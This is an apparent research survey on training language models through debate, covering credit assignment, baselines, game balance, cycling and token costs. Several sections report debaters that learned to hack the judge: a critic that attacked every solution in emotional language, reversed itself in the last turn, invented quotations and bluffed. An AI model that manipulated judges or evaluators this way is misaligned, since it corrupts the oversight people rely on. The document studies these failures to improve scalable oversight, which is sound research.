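The critic's advantage is always the proposer's advantage with the sign reversed, so if the proposer happens to write a wrong solution, the critic gets credit for almost anything it says.

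The following example keeps the critics' average at 0.3. Half the solutions are wrong, and the model writes one stronger and one weaker critique for each kind of solution.

| Solution | Critique | Critic's reward | Minus the role's average | Minus the average for that solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Stronger | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Wrong | Weaker | 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Right | Stronger | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
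| Right | Weaker | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

If the baseline is the critic's average reward across all solutions, the weaker of two critiques of a wrong solution still gets a positive advantage, and the stronger of two critiques of a right solution gets a negative one. Four-fifths of the variance in the critic's reward comes from differences between the solutions, which the critic did not write. Comparing critiques of the same solution removes that variance.

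According to Zhang, such a comparison requires the trainer to restore the exact situation before a turn, try different actions, and let the episode continue under the same rules each time. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of how much better one action is than another. Restoring the situation is hard for an agent that edits files or browses live websites, because the text of its history may omit things that affect the outcome. It is much easier in a debate. In the Gemini experiment, for example, the proposer's rebuttal prompt contains only the question and the public transcript, so copying that text restores the situation.

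The estimate of a turn's credit applies only to the opponent and judge used to produce it. It measures how much the turn helps a debater win, so if a bluff persuades the judge, a more precise method of assigning credit will reinforce the bluff more reliably.

### Branching at every turn

Arnesen, Rein and Michael restored situations by building a tree. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used much the same task as the 2023 Anthropic experiment, with assigned answers and a story hidden from the judge. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each debate had two rounds of simultaneous speeches, so a debater could answer its opponent only in the second. The researchers fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts so that its confidence would match how often it was right.

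In each rollout, the software chooses one debater as the target. Whenever the target speaks, it writes two alternative speeches and the debate splits in two. The opponent writes one speech for each version of the debate. After two rounds there are four finished transcripts, and the judge gives its confidence in the target's side for each. A speech's score is the average confidence over the transcripts that contain it.

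Suppose the target's two opening speeches are X and Y. The transcripts that begin with X end with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, and those that begin with Y end with 0.5 and 0.3. X then scores 0.65 and Y scores 0.40. The transcript at 0.4 is a lost debate, but its opening speech still beats the alternative, and the blame falls on the second speech. The tree also contains two comparisons between second speeches, 0.9 against 0.4 and 0.5 against 0.3. A debate in which the target speaks *k* times produces 2^k transcripts and

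1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1

pairs of speeches to compare. With two speeches, that is four transcripts and three pairs.

These pairs suit direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that learns from two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Arnesen and colleagues chose it because it is easier to implement and tune than PPO. Ordinary DPO uses only the label, so a speech that wins by a hair counts as much as one that wins easily. They changed the method to keep the size of the difference. If C₀ and C₁ are the scores of speeches y₀ and y₁, the target for the model is the preference probability

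P = σ(γ × (C₀ − C₁))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and γ, set to 7 for debate, controls how sharply a difference in score becomes a preference. In the example, X should be preferred to Y with a probability of 0.85. The probability is 0.97 for the wider gap between X's second speeches and 0.80 for the narrower gap between Y's. The model's own preference is

P_θ = σ(β × [log(π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

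Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting model, *x* is the prompt, and β is a constant that controls how far π may drift from π_ref. The loss is the cross-entropy between P and P_θ, which is smallest when the two agree. A small extra term pushes the model to make the better speech more probable.

The researchers tried other ways to turn the judge's confidence into a reward. The logit, which is close to what Anthropic had used, rewards a rise from 90% to 99% slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%. After one round of training, the model trained on the logit reward won 42% of its debates against the model trained on plain confidence. Both beat ordinary DPO.

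Training used two rounds of data, each with 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The final debater won 67% of its debates against an average opponent from the set of checkpoints, up from 31% before DPO. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the final model than between copies of the initial one. Models that learned to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such rise. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story.

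This result shows that branching can work, but not that it worked because individual turns received credit, since the paper doesn't compare it with a trainer that scores whole debates. In a separate experiment, Arnesen and colleagues trained models for one-round debates, and the judge was just as accurate. The second speech, the one that could contain a refutation, therefore seems to have had little effect on the verdict, which makes their two-round debates a poor test of turn-level credit.

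### Sampling one turn several times

Kenton and colleagues avoided the tree by training one turn in each debate, a method they call "prefix-then-diverge". For every question, the software picks a turn at random, generates everything before it once as a fixed prefix, and then samples several independent responses at that turn. It samples any later turns once for each response, so each response gets its own verdict. Only the responses at the chosen turn contribute to the update.

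When the software chooses the critic's turn, all the critiques in the group attack the same solution, as in the last column of the table above. When it chooses the opening turn, the group contains several solutions to one question, each with its own critique. Within each group, the prompt and role are the same, as GRPO's comparison requires. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary learning algorithm, but a developer could apply the scheme with GRPO without changing the advantage formula.

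Choosing turns at random does not bias the direction of the update. If a debate has T turns, the average update is 1/T of what training on every turn would give. However, each turn gets only a share of the batch, and adding a rebuttal cuts that share from a half to a third.

The remaining noise affects solutions more than the last turn before the verdict. The last turn's reward is noisy only because the judge's votes vary, and averaging eight of them reduces that noise. A solution's reward also depends on the single critique that follows it, which may be unusually persuasive against a correct solution or miss the error in a wrong one. More votes from the judge do not reduce this noise, but averaging over many critiques did in the Arcadia study. A trainer could sample several critiques for each solution and average the verdicts, though this would require generating more text per rollout.

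In a tree, by contrast, the opening speeches have the least noisy scores because each score is an average across half the transcripts, although transcripts that share an early speech are not fully independent. But each tree contains only one pair of opening speeches, however long the debate, and more than half the pairs come from the last turn. This allocation is awkward for debate training because the opening answer is the part that users of the finished model will see.

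| | Whole debate with a role baseline | Branching at every turn | Prefix-then-diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trainer compares | Complete debates | Two speeches after the same history | Several responses after the same history |
| Bias | None in the average update | None in fresh scores; older pairs reflect an older opponent | None in the average update |
| Main source of noise | Everything both players wrote | Few transcripts under each late speech | One continuation after each early response |
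| Effect of adding turns | More noise for each turn | Transcripts double with each turn | Each turn gets a smaller share of the batch |

The entry about older pairs refers to the second round of training, in which Arnesen and colleagues combined new pairs with those from the first round. The scores for the older pairs came from debates against a weaker opponent, and a speech that beat that opponent might lose to the current one. DPO makes it convenient to reuse old data, but branching doesn't require it, and a trainer could build trees with the current model at every step.

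For a two-turn debate, prefix-then-diverge has the clearest advantages. It fixes the critic's problem, needs no new loss function and works with any group size. But no published run isolates its contribution. Kenton and colleagues used it in all their debate experiments, so the accuracy gains and resistance to judge hacking they report are results of the whole method.

### The reward for a rebuttal

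In one version of their game, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer answer the critique before the judge decided, and they gave this rebuttal the same reward as the opening solution. The two turns can still receive different credit, although this sounds like the crude approach of giving a whole debate one score.

Suppose a strong solution has met a weak critique, and the trainer samples four rebuttals to follow them. The rebuttals win 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 of the votes. The baseline is the group mean, 0.85, so each advantage is +0.05 or −0.05. The rebuttals get almost no credit because the solution had practically won already. After a damaging critique, the rewards might instead be 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the one rebuttal that saved the debate would get an advantage of +0.45. Because all the rebuttals in a group follow the same solution and critique (a fixed prefix), comparing them separates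 the rebuttal's contribution from the solution's, even though both turns are rewarded by the same verdict.

The opening solution gets credit for what the rebuttal achieves later. That credit is deserved if the rebuttal exposes a false objection to a correct answer. If the debater instead wins by bluffing for a wrong answer, training makes the wrong answer more likely as well as the bluff. A developer could prevent this by scoring the opening solution on a verdict taken before the rebuttal, but correct solutions would then have no defence against false objections. The better choice depends on whether the judge finds honest or dishonest rebuttals more persuasive.

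The only evidence so far slightly favours the shared reward. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, verdicts stayed accurate for longer when debates included a rebuttal, and the proposer's opening answers were also more accurate. However, the proposer's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit.

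### Counterfactual baselines for critics

Another way to isolate the critic's contribution is to consider what would have happened without it. *MADA-RL* does this with an advantage that compares the critic's result with the accuracy of the earlier answers.

The accuracy of the earlier answers is fixed before the critic writes anything, so subtracting it from the critic's reward is another case of subtracting a baseline. In a simple policy-gradient method, this leaves the average update unchanged. It can make learning less noisy, but it does not change which response the critic should prefer on any given question.

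The paper's results are consistent with this. When the researchers replaced the counterfactual advantage with the standard GRPO one, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 41.9% to 41.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). They put more weight on how often the critics corrected the earlier answers. The critics did so on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model tested. But the other models had not trained as critics, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the counterfactual baseline from the effect of practice as a critic.

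The critics in MADA-RL don't face an opponent or persuade a judge, but a developer could adapt the idea to debate by asking the judge for a verdict both before and after the critique. If the judge gives a solution 0.8 of its votes when reading it alone and 0.5 after reading the critique, the critic's advantage is +0.3. This accounts for how convincing the solution was to begin with, and it works even if the trainer samples only one critique. But it ignores how much a typical critique changes the judge's mind. If nearly every critique lowers the vote by 0.3, nearly every critique gets a positive advantage, which brings back the constant push that role baselines were meant to remove. Comparing a group of critiques of the same solution avoids this problem.

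### What carries over from training agents

Since 2025, researchers have developed many ways to assign credit to individual turns of tool-using agents. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) sorts several of them by the information they use. GiGPO and HGPO compare actions taken from the same situation in different rollouts. GTPO adds rewards at individual turns, based on signals from running code. IGPO credits a turn for its information gain, or how much it contributes to finding the answer. An opponent affects each of these methods differently.

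Situations often recur in a game with a small board or on a website with a few pages, but they rarely do in a debate, where two solutions to the same problem almost never have the same wording. Prefix-then-diverge solves this by repeating situations on purpose.

Rewards for single turns can be used in debate when a program can check something about the turn, such as whether a quotation matches a passage or whether the turn follows a required format or word limit. Yuan and colleagues give a suitable formula, in which the return of turn *k* is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the game. A penalty for an overlong rebuttal therefore counts against the rebuttal and the turns before it, but not later ones. They add up the rewards before subtracting the average, because rewards at different turns can have very different ranges. If the verdict is the only reward, the sum is the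 same from every turn, so the formula gives all of a player's turns identical credit and separates them no better than the method of Liu and colleagues.

To apply information gain to debate, the trainer could ask the judge for its opinion after every turn and reward each player for the change. This would give every turn its own score, but it would also reward misleading arguments that the opponent can refute. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution a 0.8 chance of being right, a false objection lowers that to 0.3, and the proposer's rebuttal restores it to 0.8. The critic would still earn 0.5 for the objection. Debate is supposed to favour arguments that survive a reply, so the trainer has to wait for the reply before assigning the reward.

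The judge's interim opinions are safer as baselines. In this example, the critic's expected reward was 0.2 before it spoke and its final reward was 0.2, so its advantage is zero. The final verdict still determines the players' objective, and the interim opinion only removes some of the noise.

Playing out the rest of the debate several times would give a more accurate baseline. Zhang describes VinePPO, which does this for mathematical reasoning. It stops part-way through a solution, samples several continuations and averages their rewards to estimate the value of that point. In a debate, the continuations would include the opponent's replies, so the estimate would reflect the current opponent. A value network trained on past debates takes less compute to use, but it can go out of date whenever the opponent changes.

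The same method could assign credit within a turn, for example by stopping after each paragraph of a solution. Another approach in Zhang's survey removes a step from a solution and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. Because the judge in a debate is usually frozen, a trainer could delete one sentence from a critique and ask for a new verdict. This works best for the final turn, because the opponent might have replied differently to an edited earlier turn, and the trainer would have to regenerate the rest of the debate.

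Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, assess the quality of the reasoning as well as the result. They keep the role baseline of Liu and colleagues and change the advantage for a whole game to

A = A_game × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A language model sets both scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the reasoning uses general principles instead of rules of thumb about the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens from turn to turn. The trained model scored 20% on a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 10% for its starting model, a gain of only three problems. The approach has two drawbacks for debate. Since φ multiplies losses as well as wins, a player that loses with poor reasoning is penalized less than one that loses with good reasoning. The players can also learn to exploit the language model that assigns the scores, since it acts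 as a second judge.

If a debater trains against several opponents, the baseline may need to depend on the opponent too. *MAGE* (2026) trains a model against a set of fixed strategies in noughts and crosses and three-card poker, and normalises the advantages separately for each strategy. Otherwise, a narrow loss to a strong opponent would count as worse play than an easy win over a weak one. The same applies to a proposer that faces both current and older critics, because a vote share of 0.6 may be poor against a critic from the start of training but excellent against the latest one.

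## Keeping two opposed players in balance during training

A model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompt" for a question that produces such a group. In ordinary training, this happens when a question is far too easy or too hard for the model. In debate training, it also happens when one player is far too strong for the other. If the critic wins every vote, every solution gets 0 and every critique gets 1, so neither player learns.

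The problem grows quickly as the game becomes one-sided. Suppose each debate ends in a plain win or loss, the stronger player wins with probability *p*, and the trainer samples eight debates on a question. The probability that all eight have the same winner is

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

The chance that all eight debates in a group have the same winner is under 1% for evenly matched players, 43% when the stronger player wins 90% of the time, and 92% when it wins 99% of the time. Averaging several votes per debate, as Kenton and colleagues do, makes tied rewards rarer, but the remaining differences may be noise. If the critics win 63 of the 64 votes in a group of eight debates, one solution has a reward of 0.125 and the other seven have 0. A trainer that divides by the standard deviation then gives that solution an advantage of +2.65 because of a single vote.

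The usual remedies for zero-variance groups work poorly when the critic dominates. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including DAPO, which replaces these groups with fresh samples, and GRESO, which predicts which questions will be uninformative and skips them. Both need other questions where results vary, but a dominant critic wins on nearly all questions. Another method, RL-ZVP, calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, which keeps the updates going but doesn't show which of eight losing solutions came closest to winning.

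The model may also keep changing after the verdicts stop being informative. Many trainers include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 math problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. On these problems, the KL penalty dominated the update. In a one-sided debate run with such a penalty, training could gradually undo what the players had learned.

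The players do not have to win equally often, however. Let *a* be the average reward for a correct solution, *b* the average for an incorrect one, and *q* the share of solutions that are correct. Before any division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a correct solution is

a − [q × a + (1 − q) × b] = (1 − q) × (a − b)

Training therefore favours correct answers in proportion to the gap between *a* and *b*. The gap closes when a dominant critic pushes both numbers towards 0, or when a proposer that has hacked the judge pushes both towards 1. Some gap can remain even if the critic wins most debates. If correct solutions get 0.2 and incorrect ones 0.05, training still favours correct answers, though with a sixth of the strength it would have at 0.95 and 0.05. An even win rate doesn't guarantee a gap, because a judge that picks winners at random also gives each player half the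 wins.

### Why the players may circle instead of settling

Well-matched players can have a different problem, because each one's best strategy depends on what the other is doing at the time. Suppose a proposer has room to justify only one half of its solution properly, and the critic has time to check only one half. The critic wins if it checks the weak half. The proposer leaves the first half weak with probability ½ + *u*, and the critic checks the first half with probability ½ + *v*. The proposer then wins with probability

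½ − 2uv

At equilibrium, both players choose at random, so *u* and *v* are zero. If the critic checks the first half too often, the proposer learns to leave the second half weak. The critic follows, and the proposer moves back. With gradient updates of step size η, the changes are

u ← u − 2ηv

v ← v + 2ηu

Each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + v², by 1 + 4η². When η is 0.1, the distance grows by about 2% per update, so the players spiral away from equilibrium even though each improves against its current opponent.

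*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proved that a broad family of learning rules cycles in zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the available strategies. In many such games, the average of all the strategies played still converges to the equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that the classical results mostly concern this average. However, a developer releases the final weights, not an average over training. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a theoretical study of self-play for language models, acknowledges that its guarantee is for the average, while the final model is the one used.

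Neural networks add a second difficulty. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) studied games in which each player adjusts the parameters of a smooth function, and the functions' outputs determine the payoffs. They proved that gradient updates can cycle or stop at points that are not equilibria of the underlying game. They write that reaching the intended solution in this class of games is "more of an accident due to fortuitous system initialization". Their two players have separate parameters, so the proof does not cover a debate with shared weights.

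The number of possible moves is another obstacle, because a debater can make any statement of a given length. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that no algorithm can learn efficiently in so large a game without extra help. The paper's method assumes an oracle that returns the best response to a slightly randomised record of the opponent's past play. Even then, the guarantee covers only the players' moves taken together over many games. In debate training, a few gradient updates have to replace the oracle.

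None of this proves that debate must cycle. Players gradually abandon strategies that a game's equilibrium leaves unused, according to the 2017 result. If a correct, well-explained solution beats every alternative, the proposer could settle on it. Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of their players against each other and saw no clear cycling.

If the players do cycle, pulling each one back towards a reference policy after every update can damp the cycle. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares fixed references, occasional snapshots of the player, and running averages of its past policies. In the example above, if the running averages are already at equilibrium, pulling each player 3% of the way towards its average after every update would make the distance shrink by about 1% instead of growing by 2%. A fixed reference, such as the starting model in an ordinary KL penalty, also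 damps the cycle but pulls the players towards a policy that isn't the equilibrium. An outdated reference can also do harm. With a snapshot renewed every 200 updates, 10 of 40 runs collapsed, compared with none for a running average of the same mean age. These experiments used small games and board games, and the running average helped only where plain self-play cycled.

### A critic that learned to attack everything

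In published debate runs, dominance by the critic has caused more trouble than cycling. The clearest example is from Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to play both roles on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The main judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the two-turn game, the proposer gave a solution, the critic replied and the judge decided. The four-turn game added an answer from the proposer and a second turn for the critic. For comparison, they also trained without a critic, once with the judge's verdict as the reward and once with known answers.

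The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions finished between the single-player baseline and RLVR. When Qwen itself was the judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, because that judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start.

After about 50 steps of the four-turn run with the Llama judge, agreement between the verdicts and the truth fell sharply, mostly because the judge had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotional language. In the four-turn game, it often said at first that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The Qwen judge also began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly and less often.

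Accuracy could still rise because a correct solution only had to lose by less than an incorrect one. Wells and colleagues explain it in much the same way: the proposer still gains from making the best proposal it can. This makes their result more encouraging than the transcripts suggest, but the incentive would have vanished if the critic had gone on to win every vote.

The accuracy results come from a single random seed, and the researchers say they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the single-player baseline's prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from better use of a limited number of tokens. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger, since it appeared with both judges.

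### What the last mover gains

Irving and colleagues described an advantage for the second player in 2018. In their game of revealing pixels, the second player can copy any winning strategy that the first player has by ignoring the first player's moves. It can also do better by responding to them. The players alternated, so whoever moved second also moved last. The honest player won more often from that position:

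| Pixels revealed | Liar's claimed digit | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Can change during the game | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Fixed in advance | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Can change during the game | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Fixed in advance | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving second gave an advantage of 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar could change its claim, but only about 3 when it had to commit to one. The critic in Wells and colleagues' four-turn game resembles the liar that could change its claim, because it could agree with a solution and later call it wrong.

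A critic in a proposer-critic debate has two advantages. It sees the solution before it speaks, and the proposer may not get to reply. In their post on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's strength mainly to seeing the solution first. They are willing to accept some of this imbalance because it forces the proposer to write a solution that can withstand a tailored attack. Hiding the solution would also defeat the purpose of having a critic. The unanswered final speech is easier to remove because the critic does not need it to find errors.

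### Shorter critiques and smaller updates

When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of critiques, the critic began writing much longer responses and soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour the longer text, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now expect judge hacking in debate training unless the developer restricts the players.

Their restriction was a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on the critique, stated in the prompt and enforced through the reward. For a critique of *w* words with a limit of *L*, the critic's reward was

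(1 − r) − c × max(0, w − L)

where *c* sets the size of the penalty. The limit did not apply to the opening solution or to private reasoning, so the critic could study a solution at length but had to choose what to tell the judge. Accuracy followed a similar course under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. By comparison, 768 tokens is roughly 575 words of English, so critiques in the Wells experiment could be several times longer. That may explain why its critic did so much more damage, but the two projects also used different models, judges and problems.

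The limit also prevents some legitimate arguments. To show that a long derivation contains a false step, a critic may need to restate the step, explain why it looks plausible, and give a counterexample. Kenton and colleagues warn that 150 words may be too few to explain such a subtle error. They did not measure how often the critic, in its private reasoning, found an error that it then failed to explain within the limit. That count would show whether the limit mainly reduces bluster or also keeps real mistakes from being reported. The problem would probably be worse for a large software change or a research plan than for a competition problem, where one wrong equation can invalidate the solution.

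The second remedy was to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its earlier value. The spiral in the earlier example shows one reason this can help. With η at 0.1, the players complete a circle in about 32 updates and end it 87% further from equilibrium. With η at 0.025, a circle takes about 126 updates and the distance grows by only 17%. Smaller steps let each player respond to the other's changes before they become large. But the players still circle, and they also learn useful things more slowly, which is part of why debate reached its best accuracy later than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues report no run that changes only the learning rate, so it is unclear whether such a large cut was necessary once the critiques were short.

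### Giving the proposer the last word

A third option is to let the proposer reply to the critic and end the debate there. This rebuttal helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. In the two-turn game, the critic persuaded the weaker judge mostly by bluffing, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the question. When the proposer could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Two-turn debate already did better with this judge than training without a critic, and the rebuttal brought the proposer's accuracy close to what two-turn debate had reached with the standard judge.

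The rebuttal showed no benefit with the standard judge, which could already resist most of the critic's bluffs. Debates between untrained models give mixed results too. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiments, a rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy on programming questions and logic puzzles. On formal proofs, it lowered the proposer's accuracy but helped it win more debates, so the extra turn seems to have helped it defend wrong answers.

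These findings are consistent if a rebuttal helps mainly when the critic makes false claims that the judge would otherwise believe. An untrained critic has not been rewarded for bluffing, and a capable judge can check many claims itself. In that case, letting the proposer speak last may only give it the advantage the critic had before. The choice of final speaker should therefore depend on which player is misleading the judge more, which can change during training.

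### What a failed run with small models shows

Some theorists have tried to solve the problem by changing the critic's role. In debates that break a claim into parts, a dishonest player can split an easy claim into such difficult subclaims that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this known weakness with a protocol in which a prover splits the claim, an estimator states the probability that each subclaim is true, and the prover chooses which subclaim to debate next. The prover gains by finding a wrong probability. The estimator writes no critique, so it cannot sway the judge with long or emotional prose.

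Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation. An honest prover can also win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not alter the conclusion. The proof uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response. It does not show that gradient updates will bring two language models to this equilibrium. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) gives some theoretical support for trying. It reports that a learner's actual policy can converge when its opponent plays a best response, although not in ordinary self-play.

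In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a pair. Each player started as a separate copy of Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Anthropic used in 2023, and commercial models checked the final subclaims. To imitate the leader and follower, Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth. The estimator learned from labelled examples, with a penalty of (*y* − *p*)² for giving probability *p* to a subclaim, where *y* was 1 if the subclaim was true and 0 if it was false. The prover learned through GRPO, with a KL penalty for diverging from its starting model.

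Neither player improved consistently. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its penalty fluctuated throughout, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no clear learning. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator answered with probabilities near 0.5.

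Guan and Hou say that the players converged on degenerate strategies because of a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based learning. Their measurements support a simpler explanation, that the prover barely learned. Its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, and they write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The 1-billion-parameter prover was updated once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, so it received no more than about 20 updates. The estimator failed to become better calibrated even though its opponent hardly changed, so changes in the opponent cannot explain its failure.

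The experiment provides little evidence about whether models can learn the theoretical equilibrium. It does show that the protocol's incentives can't have any effect until the models can produce sensible subclaims and the labels are reliable enough to learn from. The larger runs do not settle the question of scale either. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, and models of that size are still far smaller than the ones companies would want to train with debate.

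Guan and Hou plan to address these basic problems first in future work. They would test the reliability of the labels, train the estimator separately on well-formed subclaims, and freeze it while the prover learns. After that, they would train both together, with many estimator updates for each prover update, a lower learning rate for the prover and a stronger KL penalty. The last two measures would make sense once the prover was learning quickly enough to destabilise the game. In the published runs, the prover was hardly changing, and these measures would have slowed it further.

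### Changing the rules of the game

Wells and colleagues suggest two changes to restrict the critic without shortening its arguments. One is to have both players write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other's. The critic would no longer have the last word, but it could still agree at first and attack at the end, when the proposer would have no chance to answer. The rule would work better if the critic had to state all its objections in its first speech and the judge ignored any new ones. The pixel game gives some reason to expect this to help, since the order of play mattered much less once the liar had committed to a claim.

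Their other suggestion is to penalize the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. But someone has to decide whether the proposer has succeeded, and a judge that believed the objection may also reject the defence. The proposer would also have an incentive to call every objection spurious. A developer could discourage that by penalizing the proposer for failed challenges, although an unreliable judge would then make honest challenges risky.

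The penalty is safest where a program can decide whether it applies. A simple text search would catch the invented quotations that the critic used against the weakened judge, but not a false claim about the mathematics. Anthropic's 2023 experiment verified quotations from the passage in a similar way. Kenton and colleagues also tried relaxing the contest in preliminary runs by allowing draws, but these runs did no better than the single-player baseline.

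Developers could also train the losing role more often than the other until the gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions recovered. Measuring that gap would require known answers, but only for a small set of questions. This method would allow more precise control when the players have separate weights, because with shared weights each update would also affect the stronger player.

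## Transcript length and the token cost of a debate

Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's word count to keep the game balanced, but shorter critiques also cost less. A speech can add to the cost at four points: when a player generates it, when the players re-read it before later turns, when the trainer processes it to update the weights, and when the judge reads it before voting. These costs grow at different rates as a debate gets longer, so transcript length is a poor predictor of the total cost.

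### The price of a four-turn debate

Wells and colleagues estimated what their four-turn game on competition mathematics cost to train. They used Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines that charges by the token. Each debate has six generation phases. The proposer reasons privately and writes a solution, the critic reasons privately and writes a critique, the proposer answers, and the critic speaks last. With a cap of 768 tokens per phase, a full-length debate contains

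6 × 768 = 4,608 generated tokens

Before each phase, the model reads about 200 tokens of instructions and, on average, the text of about two earlier phases, for a total of roughly 1,750 input tokens per phase and 10,000 per debate. The trainer then processes one record per player, about 3,500 tokens for the proposer and 4,200 for the critic. It trains the model only on the tokens each player wrote, about 4,600 in all. The other 3,100 are instructions and the opponent's speeches, which the trainer processes only as context.

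A training step contained 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions:

| Use | Tokens per step | Price per million | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading context | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Generating | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Training | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The total is $2.64 per step, which Wells and colleagues give as about $2.50, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Four configurations with three repeats each would cost about $3,000. Their first estimates were lower by almost a factor of ten because they forgot to multiply by the eight debates per question.

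The estimate leaves out the judge, since all six phases belong to the debaters. The judge reads four public speeches and some instructions, or about 3,300 tokens if the speeches are full length. Over 512 debates, that would add only about $0.20 at the debaters' input price. The judge's output can cost far more. Kenton and colleagues collected eight votes per rollout, and early in their single-player baseline each written evaluation ran to about 3,000 words. Eight evaluations that long total roughly 32,000 tokens, seven times as much as both debaters write in the Wells game. A server can process the transcript once for all eight votes, but it has to generate each evaluation separately.

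A proposer alone needs only the first two phases. Applying the same method to shorter games, with every phase at its cap, gives these figures:

| Per rollout | Proposer alone | Two-turn debate | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation phases | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tokens generated | 1,500 | 3,100 | 4,600 |
| Tokens read as context | 1,200 | 3,900 | 9,600 |
| Tokens in training records | 1,700 | 4,200 | 7,700 |
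| Tokens the judge reads | 1,000 | 1,700 | 3,300 |
| Cost of 512 rollouts, without the judge | $0.63 | $1.49 | $2.72 |

Going from two phases to six triples the text the players write and multiplies the context they read by eight. The whole step uses a little over four times as many tokens.

Thinking Machines retired both the debater and the weaker judge in June 2026, according to its *Models & Pricing*. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model that also uses about 3 billion parameters per token, costs several times more. At its list prices, the same step would cost nearly $10 and the run nearly $1,000. That is still cheap for a research project, but the speeches in this game are very short, and longer ones would cost more.

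### Re-reading and prefix caching

If every turn adds L tokens and the model reads the whole history each time, the total after T turns is

L + 2L + … + TL = L × T(T + 1) / 2

PSRL's *KV Cache Management*, part of a training framework's documentation, gives an example with ten turns of 1,000 tokens each. Because the model processes the whole transcript again at every turn, it processes about 55,000 tokens, although only 10,000 are new. Prefix caching avoids this repetition by storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The server can reuse these results only if the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens.

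A debate gains less from caching than a single agent does, because each player has its own instructions and private reasoning. In the four-turn game, the players read 11 earlier passages over the six phases. Eight are already in the cache of the player reading them. The other three are the solution and the rebuttal, which are new to the critic, and the critique, which is new to the proposer. Thinking Machines now charges 10–20% of the normal price for cached input. With an 80% discount, caching would halve the cost of reading context but cut the total bill by only about a tenth, since most of the bill is for generation and training. Caching would matter much more in a debate of ten or twenty turns.

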